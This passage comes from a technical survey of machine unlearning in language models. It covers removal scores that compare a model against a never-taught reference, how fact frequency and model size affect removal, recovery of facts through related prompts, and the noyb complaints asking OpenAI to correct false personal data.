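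Successive GPT models differ even more. In an earlier experiment by Giordano and Razniewski, F1 was 0.232 for GPT-5, 0.453 for GPT-5.1, 0.284 for GPT-5.2 and 0.507 for GPT-5.5. These differences came mostly from changes in recall. On Li's direct questions, however, GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-5.1, at 75.8 percent against 68.7 percent. GPT-5 evidently stored many facts that it left out when asked to list what it knew. Free recall can reveal facts that nobody thought to ask about, but a fact's absence from the list is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

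The gap may be especially wide for people. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people and for at most 16 of 100 subjects in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training made it withhold answers. People were also the worst category for DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Scout, so the difference may partly reflect how obscure the people in the sample were.

They also included 100 subjects that don't exist, such as the "Valdora Strait". GPT-5.4 made up facts for 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91. Like Kaleem's control people, invented subjects can partly replace the never-taught reference.

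### Blocking a name: the complaints against OpenAI

People who ask a chatbot provider to correct or erase a fact face the same limits as other outsiders. In April 2024, the privacy organisation noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. European law gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected or erased. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and that it could block output for prompts containing the person's name, but only by blocking everything else about the person too.

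Such a block is suppression by a filter and leaves the weights unchanged. It blocks true information along with the false date, and it might miss a question that identifies the person by their job instead of their name. In this case, the weights may also have held no false date to remove. The correct date was not available online, so the model was probably guessing, much as a model never taught Ilsa's birthplace guesses it, and deleting a training record would not stop the guessing.

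In March 2025, noyb filed a second complaint, in Norway, on behalf of a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. The invented story included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. By then OpenAI had added web search to ChatGPT, which no longer repeated the story when asked about him. According to noyb, the false information could still be in the model. An outsider can't check this through ChatGPT, because search results may be replacing the answer the model would have generated without them.

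The organisation asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and train the model further to eliminate inaccurate results. Further training could only suppress the story rather than remove it, so confirming removal would require tests on the weights, which only OpenAI can run or permit. The Austrian authority passed the first complaint to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which received it in September 2024 and said in March 2025 that the complaint was still being handled.

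## Whether removal works equally well across sizes and families

An unlearning method that works on one model may work less well or cause more damage on a larger model or one from another family. Comparisons are difficult because models start with different amounts of knowledge. In *The Silence of the Facts*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) asked unmodified Llama 3 models about well-known subjects. The average score was 0.10 for the 1-billion-parameter model, 0.38 for the 3-billion model and 0.54 for the 8-billion model. A drop of 0.40 is therefore possible for the largest model but not for the two smaller ones.

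### A score that allows for what the model knew

One solution is to divide the drop in accuracy by the drop that complete removal would cause:

$$\text{removal score} = \frac{A_{before} - A_{after}}{A_{before} - A_{never}}$$

A_never is the accuracy of the never-taught reference. A score of 0 means accuracy did not change, and a score of 1 means it fell to the reference's level. A score above 1 means the model does worse than one that never had the facts, which suggests suppression. The table gives an example with invented numbers.

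| Invented example | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 30% | 90% |
| Accuracy after | 12% | 40% |
| Never-taught accuracy | 8% | 10% |
| Drop | 18 points | 50 points |
| Removal score | 18/22 = 0.82 | 50/80 = 0.63 |

The large model lost almost three times as many points as the small one, but it is still 30 points above its reference, compared with 4 for the small model. If the small model had started at 12 percent, the score's denominator would be 4 points, and a one-point error in its final accuracy would change the score by 0.25. The score is therefore of little use for models that barely knew the facts.

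How well removal seems to work also depends on the test. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* reports results for Llama 2 7B on TOFU, including a retrained reference, so we can calculate removal scores from two of its measures, ROUGE-L overlap and the probability of the right answer.

| Method | Removal score from overlap | Removal score from probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.53 | 0.97 |
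| Gradient difference | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| NPO | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| RMU | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Gradient ascent appears about half complete by one measure and nearly complete by the other. Gradient difference has removal scores close to 1 on both, but a score near 1 means only that two averages match. Its forget-quality p-value is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸, so its truth ratios are still very different from the reference's.

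### Facts that appear often in training

Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, trained four GPT-2 models with 20 to 210 million parameters from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies. The biographies of one group, a sixth of the people, appeared ten times as often in training as the rest. The models were also trained to answer questions about half of the people, none of whom were in the groups to be unlearned. They could then answer about 80 percent of questions about the other half, who appeared in training only through their biographies.

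The researchers then made the model unlearn the answers to questions about either the frequent group or an equally large group of rarer people. They did not use the biographies in this step, so they could test the same fact either by asking which company a person worked for or by giving the model the beginning of a biography and letting it continue up to the employer's name.

In the smallest model, question scores for the unlearned employers fell well below 20 percent for both groups. But the model scored about 20 points higher at completing biographies of the frequent group than those of the other group. With refusal training, which teaches a model to reply "I don't know", biography scores never fell below 98 percent for either group, so the training had clearly suppressed the facts rather than removed them.

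Larger models lost the answers to questions but kept more of the biographies, so the gap between the two tests widened with size. Krishnan and colleagues conclude that complete erasure becomes harder as models grow. However, they trained the two larger models more gently, with a learning rate of 0.00008 instead of 0.0002 and slightly more weight on the retain set. Gentler training could also leave more of the biographies intact, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of size. The effect of frequency is better supported because it appears at every size, between groups unlearned with the same settings.

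They found a similar frequency effect for real facts in OLMo-7B, whose training text is public. "China" and "Beijing" appear near each other about 28 million times in that text, and "Aruba" and "Oranjestad" about 44,000 times. When removal reduced its other abilities by the same amount, the model forgot common facts less than rare ones. Sometimes it stopped answering questions about the common facts but still labeled the correct answers as true. That test used only correct answers, so a model that tends to say "true" would pass it, although that tendency should also have helped with the rare facts.

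To study popularity and size together, Borisiuk and colleagues trained Llama 3 models of three sizes on all 11,600 facts in their benchmark, so that each model knew them at the start. They then made the models unlearn either the most or the least popular facts. In the larger models, unlearning popular facts lowered accuracy on the retained facts more than unlearning unpopular ones did. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 41 percent on the retained facts after gradient ascent on the most popular tenth, compared with 87 percent after the least popular tenth.

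In Gemma 7B, popular facts were difficult in another way. Under the same settings, gradient ascent lowered the score for rare facts from 0.46 to 0.25 but the score for popular facts only from 0.91 to 0.85. There is no model that was never taught these facts to compare against, but different baseline scores are unlikely to explain the gap. The removal score for rare facts would be at least 0.46, its value if a never-taught model scored zero on them. For popular facts to match that, a never-taught model would have to score about 0.78 on them, which is implausible.

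Differences between model families may partly reflect the settings used. The method in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026), which alters a model's internal states while it runs, needed a strength of 0.2 to 0.3 for Llama, 0.5 for Gemma and 1.0 for Qwen to produce the same forgetting. The paper attributes this to differences in the scale of the internal states, which depends on how the developers trained the model. If a comparison uses the same strength for every family, a model could seem resistant to removal only because the strength was too low for it.

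Rare facts can also survive removal. *ShadowBench* (2026) describes models that had supposedly forgotten certain people and other subjects. For popular subjects, the forbidden name still appeared in the models' reasoning, with a leakage rate above 74 percent. The names of obscure subjects never appeared, but the models still answered 60 to 90 percent of the benchmark's indirect questions correctly.

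### Does preparing the model change the result?

Training every model on the facts first, as Borisiuk and colleagues did, makes the starting points more equal but may also make the facts easier to remove. Another study, *Anatomy of Unlearning* (Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026), compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. One had learned facts about cities only in its original training, and the other had received extra training on them. The table gives ROUGE-L scores before and after gradient ascent.

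| Facts | Original training only | With extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.69 → 0.48 | 0.99 → 0.35 |
| Popular | 0.77 → 0.92 | 0.94 → 0.21 |

Gradient difference and NPO also raised the score for popular facts in the model without extra training. The researchers suggest that this model treated unlearning as further practice on familiar material. That explanation is hard to reconcile with gradient ascent, whose loss only lowers the probability of the right answer. The removal score for those facts is negative, while the same method with the same learning rate looks effective on the version with extra training.

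This supports Deeb and Roger's suspicion that facts from a short extra round of training are easier to remove. Most of the size comparisons use such extra training, so they provide only limited evidence about facts from the original training.

### Recovering facts through related ones

In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2025) tested whether a question that mentions related people and events brings back more of what a model was meant to forget. They used OPT-2.7B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 2 13B, and two subjects, Harry Potter and US senators from 2000 to 2010. They compared WHP, which trains the model to continue prompts about the subject with generic text, and GA+KL, which combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retain set.

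They measured how well connected a prompt is by mapping which names occur together in the source texts. Each name n in the prompt adds to the score, and names far from the subject's central figures add less:

$$\text{connectedness} = \sum_n \text{freq}(n) \times 0.85^{\,\text{hops}(n)}$$

Here freq(n) is how often the prompt mentions the name, and hops(n) is the number of links to the nearest central figure. The researchers rewrote 100 poorly connected prompts per subject to mention more names, and 100 well-connected prompts to mention fewer. They used language models to rate how much of each reply was factual.

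| Rewriting | Factual recall after WHP | Factual recall after GA+KL |
|---|---|---|
| More related names | 11% → 69% | 13% → 4% |
| Fewer related names | 74% → 12% | 37% → 62% |

Related names therefore helped recovery after WHP but hindered it after GA+KL. Shah and colleagues conclude that WHP blocks the answer but leaves the associations intact, while GA+KL damages the associations, most of all for facts that share many connections.

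The rewritten prompts also contain new information. One original prompt says that Hermione cast a spell to protect her friends, and the new version names the spell, the friends, the place and the battle. A model could score well by repeating these details, which would inflate the gain after WHP but would not explain the fall after GA+KL. In the GA+KL results before rewriting, recall was higher on the well-connected prompts (37 percent) than on the poorly connected ones (13 percent), although the study's own correlations imply that connectedness should lower recall after GA+KL. Testing a model that was never taught the facts on the same prompts would have shown how much the wording alone contributes.

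The researchers compared recall on direct questions with recall on questions that appeal to authority, such as one addressed to "a Hogwarts records official". They then correlated model size with the relative increase in recall, which is the increase divided by recall on the direct question. For Harry Potter, the relative increase was smaller in larger models, with correlations of −0.92 for WHP and −0.96 for GA+KL. For senators, the correlation was +0.87 for WHP and −0.12 for GA+KL. Each correlation is based on only four models, and only the −0.96 is statistically significant.

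The choice of measure matters as much as the subject. The table shows the senators after GA+KL.

| Model | Direct question | Appeal to authority | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 4.7% | 9.7% | 5.0 | 106% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.0% | 19.3% | 13.3 | 222% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.0% | 34.0% | 14.0 | 70% |
| Llama 2 13B | 19.7% | 36.3% | 16.7 | 84% |

The gain in points has a correlation of +0.99 with model size, but the relative gain has almost none. For Harry Potter after GA+KL, every model gained about 16 points, and the relative gain shrinks with size only because the larger models started higher. The smallest model is the only one from the OPT family, so its results could reflect family instead of size.

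These figures can't be turned into removal scores because there is no reference model that was never taught the facts, and the figures imply inconsistent starting points. For Llama 2 13B on Harry Potter, adding the reported drop to the score after unlearning gives an original recall of about 42 percent for WHP and 57 percent for GA+KL, although both methods started from the same model.

### Similar forgetting at four sizes

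*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* compares four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, after unlearning 10 percent of TOFU. The paper's method, MASC, lowers the right answer only as far as needed to stop it from dominating the alternatives. At each position in the answer, it compares the right word piece y with the set S of the model's ten most likely alternatives:

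$$p = \frac{e^{z_y}}{e^{z_y} + \sum_{v \in S} e^{z_v}}$$

The z's are the scores the model gives each word piece before converting them to probabilities. On TOFU, training stops once p exceeds 0.70 at no more than 47.5 percent of positions in a small sample of forget-set answers. If a 20-piece answer meets this condition, at least 11 pieces have a probability of at most 0.70, so the chance of reproducing the whole answer word for word is at most 0.70¹¹, or about 2 percent. This limit does not apply to paraphrases of the answer.

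Before unlearning, the larger models had memorised more. By the fitted trend, the 7-billion-parameter model's overlap score was about twice the 0.5-billion-parameter model's on the original questions and about a third higher on paraphrased questions. After unlearning with either MASC or SimNPO, a variant of NPO, the fitted scores on the original questions were 0.38 to 0.41 at every size. The score for kept abilities rose from about 0.41 in the smallest model to about 0.61 in the largest.

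A fixed stopping rule could bring models of any size to a similar level, but SimNPO doesn't use this rule and showed the same pattern. The improvement in kept abilities is harder to interpret, because larger models probably scored higher before unlearning too.

Similar final scores also don't mean equally complete removal. Before any training on TOFU, the smallest model scored 0.20 on the original questions and the largest 0.43. Unlearning therefore returned the largest to roughly where it began and left the smallest at twice its initial score. If the largest model scored about 1 before unlearning, the fitted trend puts the smallest at about 0.49. With the initial models as the reference, the removal scores would be

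$$\frac{0.49 - 0.39}{0.49 - 0.20} \approx 0.34 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1.00 - 0.41}{1.00 - 0.43} \approx 1.04$$

This makes removal look far more complete in the large model. But the initial models are a poor reference, because they were never trained on TOFU's style of answer. A small model trained only on the retained authors would probably score above 0.20. If it scored 0.35, the small model's removal score would rise to 0.71. The flat line is therefore compatible with either nearly equal or very unequal removal across sizes.

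### Do the findings conflict?

In both Krishnan and colleagues' tests and the MASC study, models of every size lost much of their ability to answer questions. The leftover knowledge that grew with model size appeared when Krishnan and colleagues had the models complete biographies. The MASC study has no comparable test, since its paraphrased prompts are also questions. Shah and colleagues instead measured how much a change in wording increases recall.

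Other comparisons disagree, even for the same pair of models. LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, has versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (2026) reports that the larger version was harder to make forget and that its general abilities were better preserved. In *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026), gradient ascent hardly affected the smaller version, which still scored 98 percent on the forget set, but it cut the larger version's score to 55 percent and its retain-set score to 66 percent. The paper concludes that the direction and strength of the size effect are not consistent across architectures.

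A model's training history may matter as much as its size. In Yu and colleagues' tests of training order, the effect of removal showed no steady trend with size. Gradient ascent lowered the log-probability of refusals learned in the first of the four training stages by 7.9 in the smallest Llama model, 14.9 in one with 8 billion parameters and 0.5 in one with 13 billion. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the drop ranged from 2.9 to 14.9 depending on the stage in which the refusals were learned. Gradient ascent made the refusals slightly more likely in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned them last.

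Evidence on model families is just as mixed. Jang and colleagues found unlearning about equally effective in Zephyr, Mistral and Llama 3, while Jiang and colleagues could reverse edits more easily in GPT-2 XL than in Llama 3 8B. Families also differ in what they know at a given size, and Yang and Yeung found that they differ in how much the results of retraining vary by chance. A difference in results between two families may therefore have nothing to do with the unlearning method.

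### What the evidence covers

The text-only studies in this section cover models with 20 million to 14 billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues note that unlearning experiments have largely stayed below 10 billion, and ask whether the results hold for larger models. *UCD* (2025) attributes the small sizes to the computing power required, and tests existing methods only up to Llama 2 13B. Its own method was also tested on Llama 2 70B, where it came close to a retrained model's forgetting scores. But that method adjusts the choice of words as the model writes and leaves the weights unchanged, so the result is evidence about suppression at that size, not removal.

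DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than 100 times as many as any model in this section whose weights were changed. Many frontier models also differ from those models in being mixtures of experts and working through a problem before answering. Extrapolating from three or four small models to that scale would be unjustified even if the studies agreed on the direction of the trend. Shah and colleagues also leave open whether their trends continue.

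Frequency is a better guide to how well removal will work, because its effect appears both in models trained from scratch and in OLMo's original knowledge. A fact that appears millions of times in a frontier model's training data will probably be harder to remove cleanly than one that appears a few hundred times. Large models also tend to know more related facts, from which they could infer a missing one. We can't predict from either point how much of a given fact would survive removal.

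The removal score could measure that directly, but for a frontier model A_never is affordable only for invented facts added in extra training.
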